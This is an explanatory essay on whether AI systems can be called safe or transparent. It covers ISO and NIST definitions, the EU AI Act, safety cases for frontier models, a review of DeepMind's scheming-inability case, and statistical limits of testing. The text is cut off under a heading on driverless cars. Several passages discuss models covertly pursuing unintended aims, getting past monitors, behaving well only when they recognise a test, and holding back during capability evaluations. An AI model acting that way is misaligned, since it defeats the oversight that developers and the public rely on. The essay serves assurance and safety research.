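# Whether current AI systems can be called safe or transparent, and what evidence would show it

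## What safe, trustworthy, robust and transparent mean

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often describe them as safe, trustworthy, robust or transparent, and regulators and standards bodies use the same words in their requirements. Describing a particular system this way is a claim that evidence can support or undermine. Engineers use "assurance" to mean both justified confidence in such a claim and the work of producing it. Assurance is an old practice in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices. It is harder for AI, and hardest for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), because of the way developers make them.

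In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, so if a tax program refuses a deduction, somebody can find and read the line of code responsible. A large AI model has no such line for most of what it does. Its developers write a fairly short program that multiplies and adds numbers, and the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers called parameters, or "weights". During training, a computer runs the model on a vast number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the output's score on some measure. Nobody chooses the individual values, and nobody can tell from reading them how the model will answer a new request. The International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, says that how and why such models come to behave as they do is "often difficult to predict, even for developers". It also describes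 an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, do not on their own reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

A deployed AI system combines a model with its operator's standing instructions, filters that screen requests and replies, connections to data and tools, and rules about who may use it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) likewise describes the model as something that an engineered AI system can use to carry out its tasks. Inside Privacy's summary of the 2026 report describes agents as systems that can plan, reason and use tools to complete real-world tasks. An agent with access to email or a company's servers can cause damage before anyone has read its output.

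### Safety and tolerable risk

Safety engineers had a definition of safety long before large AI models existed. In *Safety aspects* (Guide 51, 2014), ISO and IEC, the two worldwide federations that write most international technical standards, define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". This definition depends on three others.

- Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.
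- Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. The probability depends in turn on people's exposure to the hazard, on whether a hazardous event occurs, and on whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm.
- Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, going by the current values of their society.

"Safe" in this sense does not mean free of all risk. ISO/IEC warn that the public tends to understand the word as protection from every hazard, and they advise writers of standards to replace the adjective with a statement of the objective where possible, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

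Somebody has to choose the tolerable level of risk. Guide 51 lists factors that may go into the choice, including cost and the balance between an ideal of absolute safety and what is achievable, and calls for the level to be reviewed whenever better technology becomes affordable. Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, notes in its 2023 entry on *safety* for electrical energy storage that intolerable risk should be defined case by case. A developer who calls a model safe without stating a level has still chosen one for everyone the model affects.

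Calling a system "safe" is incomplete without specifying a harm, a setting, a group of users, a period and a tolerable level of risk. Suppose a hospital announces that its chatbot is "safe for patients". The first step in Guide 51 is to identify the likely users, including vulnerable ones. Here they are adults with appointments, parents asking about a child, and people who read the language poorly. The second step is to identify the intended use and foreseeable misuse. The chatbot is meant to answer questions about bookings and how to prepare for a procedure, but a man might describe his chest pain to it instead of calling an ambulance. The hazard is that he gets a booking link when he needs emergency care.

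The hospital can now claim that, over the twelve months after launch, the chatbot will fail to advise an emergency call in at most one in 10,000 conversations in which people who reach it through the hospital's website describe emergency symptoms. With 40,000 such conversations in the year, that allows four failures. Some of the four people will ring for help anyway, which lowers the risk, but one may die. The hospital's board has to decide whether it accepts that risk, and Guide 51 lets it compare the figure with that of a similar service, such as the telephone line the chatbot replaces. An advantage of this claim is that it can turn out false. It also stops applying when its terms change. If the hospital swaps in a newer model or opens the service to its children's ward, last year's evidence is about a different system or different users. A claim in this form goes at the head of a safety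 case, the structured argument that engineers use to tie a claim to its evidence.

The harm also needs naming because a definition of safety can leave out serious wrongs. Guide 51's definition covers harm to health, property and the environment. A recruitment tool that systematically marks down women damages none of these, so it could be "safe" in the engineers' sense and still do serious wrong. European lawmakers, discussed below, added fundamental rights to the list.

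### Trustworthiness and robustness

"Trustworthy" is a broader term. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for information technology, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", with a note that verifiability includes measurement and objective evidence. Even a system that always behaves well is therefore not trustworthy in this sense if nobody can check its behaviour. Trustworthiness also differs from trust, which is the confidence people have in a system and can be high even when it is unwarranted.

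The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) breaks the word into seven characteristics in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework. A trustworthy system is:

- valid and reliable: it does the job it is meant for, and goes on doing it
- safe: under defined conditions it does not endanger people, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and recovers from mishaps
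- accountable and transparent: people can get information about it, and somebody answers for its results
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means
- protective of privacy
- fair, in that the people responsible for it keep harmful bias in check.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics, since a system that does not do its job cannot be trustworthy however private or fair it is. It treats accountability and transparency as bearing on all the others. The characteristics can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are scarce, and a more accurate system may be harder to interpret. NIST gives no formula for resolving these conflicts and leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment in each context. The agency is revising the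 framework, but under the current version, a developer that calls a model trustworthy because it did well on safety tests has reported on only one of the seven characteristics.

Two documents from July 2022 define robustness differently. ISO and IEC's general AI terminology defines it as the "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a comparison of terms across standards by a working group of their joint AI committee, reproduces this wording. The trustworthiness vocabulary, which NIST follows, instead uses "a variety of circumstances". No finite set of tests could establish performance under *any* circumstances. Performance under "a variety" of circumstances is achievable, but the claim means little until the speaker lists them. Neither definition requires the level of performance to be good, so a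 system that is wrong half the time under all circumstances would qualify as robust. NIST adds the more demanding idea that a system should keep potential harm to people low when it is in an unexpected setting.

NIST discusses deliberate attacks mainly under security and resilience, while researchers who test language models usually count resistance to attack as robustness. From here on, robustness means that a system behaves as intended even when inputs are unusual or chosen by an attacker.

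### What the EU AI Act asks of high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these properties legal requirements, mainly for "high-risk" systems. These are either stand-alone systems in fields listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, employment and education, or parts of products that EU safety law already regulates. A frontier model comes under the high-risk rules when someone builds it into such a system, for example one that ranks job applicants.

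Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, is about transparency towards deployers, the organisations that put a system to use. Providers must design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that state, among other things:

- the intended purpose
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that a deployer can expect
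- circumstances, foreseeable misuse included, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- the measures for human oversight
- where relevant, how to collect and interpret the system's logs.

Article 13 requires a provider to describe the system's capacity to explain its output only "where applicable". All the information the article requires goes to the deployer, so an applicant whom the system ranked last receives none of it directly.

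In the European Commission's text of the EU AI Act, Article 15 requires providers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout the system's life. They must declare the system's accuracy figures, make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and protect it against outsiders who try to change its behaviour, including by corrupting its training data or crafting inputs that cause mistakes. The article sets no numerical thresholds, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and the parallel ones for general-purpose models in Article 55.

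The Joint Research Centre (2023), the Commission's science service, concluded that a system may meet the cybersecurity requirement through measures outside the model, even though methods for securing the models themselves are limited. It added that compliance may not be feasible for some high-risk systems built on emerging AI technologies.

None of these duties binds anyone yet, so a provider that advertises conformity with Article 15 today is describing its preparations. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the start date of the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 for the Annex III fields and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The general start date was 2 August 2026 until an amending law postponed it, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

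### Three senses of transparency

Article 13 conflates several things called transparency, and much confusion about AI comes from doing the same. It helps to distinguish three kinds.

**Disclosure** is information about how a developer built and tested a system and how people use it. Standards bodies mainly use "transparent" in this sense. In the joint committee's list of terms, a transparent system is one about which the relevant stakeholders can get appropriate information, such as its limitations, design choices and data sources. The list has a separate entry for a transparent *organisation*, which communicates its activities and decisions. In November 2025 ISO and IEC published *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*, a catalogue of information to disclose. Its final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) sorts the items by level: the social and environmental context, the system, the model and the datasets.

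An **explanation** gives the reasons for a single output, such as why the system turned down a particular loan. ISO and IEC call this explainability and require that a person be able to understand the important factors behind the result. They add in a note that an explanation need not show that the result was the best one. Definitions differ between documents. NIST associates transparency with "what happened", explainability with "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability with "why", whereas ISO and IEC put "why" under explainability. AI researchers mostly use interpretability to mean the study of a model's internal computations, and the sections below use it that way.

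**A reliable record** shows which inputs the system received, what it produced, and which actions it took and when. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* lists record-keeping as an EU requirement separate from transparency to deployers. The record matters most for agents. If an agent deletes a customer database overnight, engineers need the log before they need an explanation of the model's reasoning, and they need to know that nothing could have altered the log.

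A system can have any of these without the others. An open-weight model, for example, is one whose developer has published the parameters for anyone to download and run. People often call such models transparent because outsiders can examine and experiment on them. But the developer may have published nothing about the training data or the tests it ran, and the parameters don't explain why the model gave a particular answer. When someone runs the model on their own computer, nobody else need receive a record of what it did. According to IISD's summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026 lists misuse of open-weight models as harder to trace and to prevent. A hospital that runs the same model on its own machines can keep a complete log, but it has to set up the logging itself, since open weights don't provide it. Just as commonly, a company keeps its weights secret and serves the model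 over the internet, where it can log every request while telling the public very little. Disclosure laws, which a later section covers, mostly address that lack of public information.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

If safety depends on users and setting, it is odd to call a model safe before anyone has deployed it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue this in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is the phishing email, which lures its reader to a malicious web page. The text itself is an ordinary email, perhaps about an urgent deadline, and the harmful content is on the linked page, which the model has no access to. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write any emails. They argue the same about biology, where most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are general questions of synthetic biology, and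 about disinformation, where they cite research that true but misleading posts did some fifty times more than false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy. In each case the model lacks the information needed to tell good uses from bad, and better training cannot supply it.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in email scanners. Because any model can be misused, they argue that attempts to provoke harmful behaviour before release ("red teaming") should serve as early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They also want assessors to consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools already make possible. They rated the marginal risk of open models as low for automated discovery of software flaws and substantial for non-consensual intimate images. The rating for software flaws applied to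 the models of early 2024, and assessors have to revisit it as models become more capable.

The thesis is mainly about misuse, and its authors think it applies less strongly to accidents and other malfunctions. They also allow exceptions within misuse. For example, sexual images of children are wrong however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them in every setting.

Cullen O'Keefe replied within weeks, in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), that some protective measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe two traditions behind this disagreement. Traditional safety engineers work "downstream", assessing a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather.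 People who work on frontier models look "upstream" at questions that don't depend on one application, such as whether a model could evade human control or would explain how to make a bomb.

The upstream concerns are the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. If training has given a model the ability to break into computer networks, or a disposition to work around restrictions that block its task, the model keeps that trait whether it is used in a hospital, in a bank or on a student's laptop. The argument from missing context is also somewhat weaker for agents. In the phishing example, a person holds the dangerous part of the plan while the model writes one innocent piece. An agent that works for hours with its own access to files and accounts sees far more of the plan, and if it exceeds its instructions, there may be no malicious person involved.

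Guide 51's terms make the dispute much less contentious. A hazard is a potential source of harm, while risk also depends on exposure and the chance of avoiding the harm. A model's dangerous ability is a hazard wherever the model is deployed, but how much risk it creates depends on the deployment, specifically on who can reach the model and what safeguards are in place. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that "this model is safe" is too incomplete a claim to be true or false. "This model cannot do X, even with skilled help" is specific enough, and if a developer can show it, it can serve as a premise in the safety argument for every setting where X is the concern.

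Guide 51 also ranks protective measures, and it gives work on the model a higher priority than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Inherently safe design comes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. The reason for this order is that even well-designed guards fail or people defeat them, and users ignore instructions. For an AI system, filters and monitoring are guards. A company that hosts its own model can maintain and repair them. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without those guards, and the only protection left is what training built into the parameters, which lasts until somebody trains the model further.

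## How a safety case links a claim to its evidence

Everything in a safety case supports one statement, the top claim. For the hospital chatbot, the claim is that it stays within the limit of one missed emergency in 10,000. The claim applies only in a defined setting, which here is one version of the chatbot used by adults who reach it through the hospital's website.

Describing the setting includes drawing a boundary around the system. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that designers put whatever they control inside the boundary and leave the rest of the world outside. If they draw it too small, they miss risks they are responsible for fixing, and if they draw it too large, they have to answer for risks they can't affect. The chatbot's filters and the staff who read its logs belong inside the boundary, while the ambulance service belongs outside.

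Nobody can check the top claim all at once, so the author splits it into three sub-claims: the chatbot recognises emergency symptoms in the words patients use, it advises a call whenever it recognises them, and the hospital will not change the model during the year. The argument is the reasoning for why the top claim follows if all three are true. Evidence supports each sub-claim. For the first, it might be that the chatbot missed none of 30,000 test messages written by emergency nurses. The author also states the assumptions, for instance that patients will write in English.

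Engineers use the word "defeater" for a reason that the step from evidence to claim might fail even though the evidence is true. Suppose a medical chatbot is tested on symptoms written up by nurses, such as "central chest pain, radiating to the left arm". The test results are genuine, but the chatbot may still miss the warning signs when a frightened man at home types "chest feels tight, prob nothing". A good safety case author looks for defeaters and either answers each one or admits that it is still open.

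### Where the practice comes from

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Energy, petrochemical and transport companies had traditionally assured safety by following set rules about product design. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s made people doubt this approach, because it gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). Offshore oil is the best-known example. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and the public inquiry recommended that every operator in British waters submit a safety case to the regulator. Aerospace companies, defence ministries and makers of self-driving cars also write safety cases.

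A list of passed tests leaves readers to work out what the results show together. A safety case has to include an argument that these were the right tests and that they are enough, and the system counts as unsafe until that argument succeeds. Buhl, Sett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) add that the claim has to be about an outcome, such as "the system is safe enough", and not about the methods used, such as "we followed the standard" or "we used the latest test methods".

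The same goes for a developer's own rules. The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, company-wide policies that commit them to stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. A developer can satisfy its framework by showing that a model is below the thresholds. In a safety case, it would also have to explain why a model below them is safe enough to deploy.

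Practitioners mostly think safety cases are effective in practice, but Buhl, Sett and colleagues found little empirical evidence for this, and such evidence is hard to obtain. Critics in established industries have complained for years that safety cases give false assurance, because adequate ones are difficult to write and review.

### Inability, safeguards and trust

Joshua Clymer and colleagues applied the method to catastrophic risks from AI in *Safety Cases* (2024), and later work has built on their categories of argument. The main arguments are that the model cannot cause the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, and that the model can be trusted not to cause it.

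In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried, or if a user asked it to. The evidence is mostly tests of dangerous abilities and a record of elicitation, which is testers' efforts to get the model's best performance. The argument no longer holds once the model's abilities grow, which can happen without a new model as users find better prompts and programmers write better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and memory. Buhl, Sett and colleagues address this in a sample safety case by adding buffers. The developer allows for a year of expected gains from prompting and scaffolding, plus the gains from a set amount of further training, and must prepare a new safety case once the model's gains exceed these buffers.

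The top claim in the sample safety case is demanding. It treats a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. No developer could measure a chance that small by running capability tests, so nearly all the confidence would have to come from the argument.

In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model, or someone using it, could do the harm, but claims that something would stop them. Filters might block the request, or a monitor might catch the action in time for staff to intervene. Testing the model alone can't show that these safeguards work, so the developer has to get skilled people to try to defeat them, then report how often they succeed, how quickly anyone notices, and what happens next. If the worry is the model's own conduct, the testers have to act like a model trying to get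 past its monitors. The argument can fail suddenly if an attacker finds a new way through or a thief copies the weights and runs them without filters. It also weakens gradually as models get better at evading the monitors.

A trust argument is that the model could do the harm and might well get the chance, but will not do it. The evidence would be how the model behaves when it has the opportunity, what its developers know about how training shaped it, and perhaps an examination of its internal computations. Each of these is weaker than it sounds, since a model that had recognised a test would also behave well in it. The argument no longer holds if the model is retrained, because its dispositions may change, or if it is used in circumstances unlike any in which people have observed it.

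In 2024, Buhl, Sett and colleagues expected inability arguments to be enough for the AI systems of that time, and other kinds of argument to become necessary once models had significantly more dangerous abilities. Those other arguments are now necessary for cyberattacks with at least one model, Astra, which meets the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

### A worked example

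Inability arguments are still the most fully worked out. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) shows how the steps of one connect, using cyberattacks as the risk. Researchers from GovAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, wrote the template. Its top claim is that a model does not have abilities that pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer supports this claim by working from risk models to proxy tasks, and then to test results. The water company in the example below is invented.

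A risk model describes who might do the harm and how the AI would help. Suppose the developer's specialists write several, including one in which a criminal with ordinary computer skills uses the AI to get into a water company's control system and cut off a city's water. The sub-claim is that these risk models cover every serious route to harm. Its defeater is a route the specialists missed. For example, they may have considered only outsiders and forgotten an employee who already has a password.

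The developer can't test the model on a real water company, so it builds a proxy task, a safe exercise that stands in for the attack. Here it is a simulated company network with planted weaknesses. Any model able to carry out the attack must also be able to complete the exercise, so that failing the exercise shows a model can't carry out the attack. The exercise must therefore be no harder than the real attack. The defeater for this step is that the simulated network might have up-to-date defences while the real company runs ten-year-old software, in which case a model could fail in the laboratory and succeed against the city. A model that passes an easy exercise may still be unable to carry out the attack, but the developer would need a harder exercise or a different argument to show that.

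The test conditions come next: how many attempts the model gets, and with which tools, how much computing time and how much expert help. These have to match what a real attacker could bring. The defeater is weak elicitation. For example, three testers might spend two weeks on a model, while thousands of people will spend a year trying to get more out of it after release.

In the results, the model completes none of the twenty exercises. The defeater to look for in the logs is a reason for failure other than inability. A fault in the simulation could have made the exercises impossible to finish, or the model might have refused or held back.

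A safety case also depends on an easily overlooked step, which is inferring that results from the model tested in March still apply to the one customers are using in November with new tools attached. Any improvement bigger than the developer allowed for is a defeater for this step.

Feakins and colleagues found a gap in the template. It supports the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly with evidence, without an argument explaining why that evidence is enough. Anyone writing out that argument would have had to notice that "no risk" is a far stronger claim than any number of failed exercises could support.

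### How doubts compound

Suppose reviewers now put a figure on each step of the water company case. All of these numbers are invented.

| Step | Confidence that it holds, if the steps above it hold |
|---|---|
| The risk models cover every serious route to harm | 90% |
| A model able to do the harm could complete the proxy tasks | 90% |
| Testers got as much out of the model as attackers would | 85% |
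| The recorded failures reflect a lack of ability | 98% |
| The model gains no important ability before the case expires | 95% |

The chance that all five steps hold is the product of these figures, 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.64. That leaves roughly a 36% chance that at least one step fails. For five equally strong steps to give 95% overall, each would need to be about 99% likely to hold.

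The calculation can also help in deciding where to put more work. Raising the third figure to 95% through better elicitation would bring the total to about 72%. Removing every doubt about the recorded failures would bring it only to 65%, although a simulation fault is probably easier to fix.

A model may still be safe when the argument for its safety fails. If the safety claim were true in half of those cases, overall confidence would be 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5, or 82%. A second argument can raise confidence more than this. Suppose the developer is also 70% confident that its safeguards would stop an attack. If the two arguments fail independently, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.36 × 0.30, or about 89%. But independence is hard to achieve. If the same team wrote both arguments, and nobody on it knew about the water company's old software, both may fail for the same reason.

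### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave outsiders a real argument to search for defeaters. The top claim was that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The argument has two branches, and the claim follows if both hold. The first is that a model would need both stealth on a par with the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running) to cause severe harm this way. The second is that tests on proxy tasks show that Gemini lacks at least one of these.

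*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by a team of six people who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part. The reviewers thought well of much of the case. They called the tests thoughtful, commended DeepMind for releasing them, and found the case more open about its structure and possible defeaters than most public justifications for deploying a frontier model.

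Their most serious objection is to the first branch. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm unless they are exceptionally skilled at avoiding it, so a model under comparable oversight would need exceptional stealth too. The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or case studies behind this premise, only a short paragraph of analogy, and they gave counter-examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost more than $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system caused severe harm without hiding anything, because the usual checks failed.

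Knight Capital's loss is weaker evidence because it falls well short of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. Both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's claim concerns a model that intends harm and has to get past people who might notice. But the CrowdStrike incident still weakens the premise. If one bad change can pass ordinary checks by mistake, a scheming model would only have to make a bad change that looks like a mistake. That takes some stealth, but DeepMind gave no strong reason to think it takes as much as the most skilled humans have.

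The reviewers had to choose their own threshold for "severe harm" because DeepMind's paper does not define the term. They also could not tell whether "the model" included its tools, memory and filters. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean deployment to a research team or to the whole of Google, with roughly 185,000 employees and control over Search, Android and Chrome. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything or had written it as research.

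The safety case also had no expiry conditions, which the reviewers considered a basic problem. Situational awareness and some of the skills that make up stealth are useful in a product, so a developer that wants a better assistant is constantly working to give its models abilities that the safety case depends on them lacking.

The team also tried to use confirmation theory, a formal method, to score how strongly each piece of evidence supported its claim. The two people who did the scoring found it a good discipline but couldn't use the results directly, which is a reason for caution about percentages like those in the table above.

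### What established assurance practice would add

More broadly, Feakins and colleagues argue that researchers who write about safety cases for frontier AI justify them by pointing to aerospace and nuclear power, but leave out most of what engineers in those industries do. The largest omission is that those engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and continue it until the system is taken out of service. Most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished, and the argument for releasing it is that testers found nothing seriously wrong. Engineers test aircraft engines against bird strikes, but an aeroplane is safe to fly because of decisions its designers made throughout development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the case.

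For AI, those earlier decisions would include what to leave out of the training data so that a model learns less about biological weapons, and whether to pursue a design that performs better but makes the model's written reasoning harder to follow. Feakins and colleagues also want the safety case to cover the organisation. They reject the suggestion that a company's culture and training matter only for weaker systems, and say that more capable systems may depend more on a safe organisation around them. They warn that a safety case can become "paper safety", a formality that confirms what the company had already decided, if there is no record of how the developer found and reduced hazards during development.

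The charge is fair as a description of most of the literature, though Buhl, Sett and colleagues mention that in some industries the case begins before development and is updated throughout. The remedy will be harder to apply than the comparison with engines suggests. An engineer can calculate how thickening a turbine blade changes its strength, but a developer who removes a category of documents from the training data has to train the model and test it to find out what changed. The developer would still depend on tests, but evidence from the whole life of a model would reveal problems that a final round of tests misses, such as one that appeared halfway through training and then stopped showing.

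### Aspiration, and the order of work

OpenAI has since moved the starting point earlier. On 28 September 2026 it published early guidelines for structured safety documents that it thinks a developer should complete before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star we are building towards". The company concedes it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

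OpenAI's guidelines cover training, containment and monitoring, according to a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*). A second member of staff writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team must answer it. The document then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert. The developer also prepares a plan for halting every affected run if a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines the case. Safety engineers would call the dissent report a search for defeaters and the halting plan an expiry condition. The reviewers of DeepMind's case had found it lacking in both. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

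Ajeya Cotra, who investigates AI companies for the independent evaluator METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that producing and publishing much more concrete evidence should come before verifying safety cases. She writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or refute. No settled method exists for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and no company has made a set of public claims that covers all the important questions. Cotra argues that some of this evidence should come from outside investigations that work like ordinary science.

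The DeepMind review supports her point about verification. Six people spent about four person-months reviewing one of the clearest public safety cases and had to define its central term themselves. An auditor who approved a claim whose central term was undefined would be certifying very little.

Yet the same review is also the best evidence for writing the argument down early. Readers could challenge the premise about human oversight because DeepMind had stated it as a step that the conclusion needed. If the company had published only test scores, readers would have had much less reason to ask whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth, and no one would have known to look for evidence on it. A draft safety case is a good way to find out which evidence is missing. OpenAI's and Cotra's positions are compatible up to this point, and her objection applies fully only when somebody treats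 the draft as permission to proceed.

OpenAI's guidelines do use the document that way, since leaders rely on it to decide whether a run continues. Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the course of AI, thinks such decisions will go wrong. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), he argues that nobody knows even in theory how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, and that companies under heavy pressure to continue will carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". He wants immediate limits on AI development, which this argument supports. If he is right that nobody knows how to make such a case, though, OpenAI's procedure should result in a veto for any model capable enough to be dangerous, and everyone who holds that veto works for OpenAI, which wants the model.

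Outsiders could judge whether those decisions were sound if they could read the arguments. Under the guidelines, as Wallstreetcn describes them, the public gets the findings of investigations into serious incidents. The safety documents go to internal oversight bodies, and auditors get enough access to check them. If the documents stay private, nobody else will be able to do for OpenAI's training runs what Barrett's team did for Gemini.

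## What a count of failures can prove

Much of the evidence in a safety case is a count of tests run and tests failed. The hospital's chatbot missed none of 30,000 test messages, and the hospital wants to claim that the chatbot will miss at most one emergency in 10,000. A short calculation shows how the test result relates to that claim, and why no test of practical size can support the claims people most want to make about frontier models.

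### The limit that a clean record sets

Let p be the chance that a system fails on one trial. Assume that p is the same for every trial and that one result has no influence on the next. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, so the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

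(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n this limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

For the chatbot, the limit is 3/30,000, or one in 10,000, so the hospital's test was just big enough. A single miss would have raised the limit to about 4.7/n, and the hospital would have needed about 47,000 messages to support the same claim.

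The limit shows how high the true failure rate could plausibly be despite a clean record. If the rate were any higher, a run this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. The limit is not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower, or zero, and can't be determined from the test. The last column of this table assumes a model that answers a billion requests a day.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit | Failures a day the limit still allows |
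|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Real test sets are near the top of the table. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts their typical size at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Whether 300,000 failures a day would matter depends on what counts as a failure. Clumsy replies would matter little, but even one case of usable help with a chemical weapon would be too many, and 10,000 clean tests are far too little evidence that it won't happen.

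### Why testing runs out

Aviation engineers met this problem decades ago, because some aircraft equipment must fail less than once in a billion hours. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to confirm such a rate by testing, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or about ten billion hours, the expected wait for the first failure is more than 1.1 million years with one copy of the system on test. Testing 10,000 copies reduces the wait to 114 years, but one failure is still too few for a sound estimate.

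According to Butler and Finelli, software failures involve chance because chance determines which inputs a program receives. The software itself doesn't wear out, and it either handles a given input correctly or it doesn't.

They also examined two ways around the long wait. One is to keep fixing bugs and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions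 of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing can't establish independence either. If two versions shared a failure once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably miss it.

Littlewood and Strigini published the same conclusion in 1993 and found it still valid in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). The limit on what can be demonstrated depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing someone will pay for, so they rejected the common reading that it is a fixed number, such as one failure in 10,000. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, itself acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to show by statistical testing.

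Computers can now run far longer simulated tests than in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini point out that other doubts then dominate, such as whether the software running the tests works properly and whether the judge of the results can be trusted. The judge's reliability matters a great deal for language models, because the judge is often another model. If it detects only a share s of the failures, a clean record limits p × s, and the limit on p becomes 3/(n × s). With a judge that detects half of the failures, 10,000 clean tests give the same limit as 5,000 with a perfect judge, so the limit doubles from 3 to 6 in 10,000.

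The sample safety case in the previous section treated a one-in-ten-million chance per year of a mass-casualty event as unacceptable. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take 30 million years of operation without such an event. Littlewood and Strigini would give a developer in this position three choices: keep the system out of use, deploy it and admit to limited confidence, or set a less demanding requirement. They regard the last as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which nobody should present as a technical finding.

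### Ten years of driverless cars

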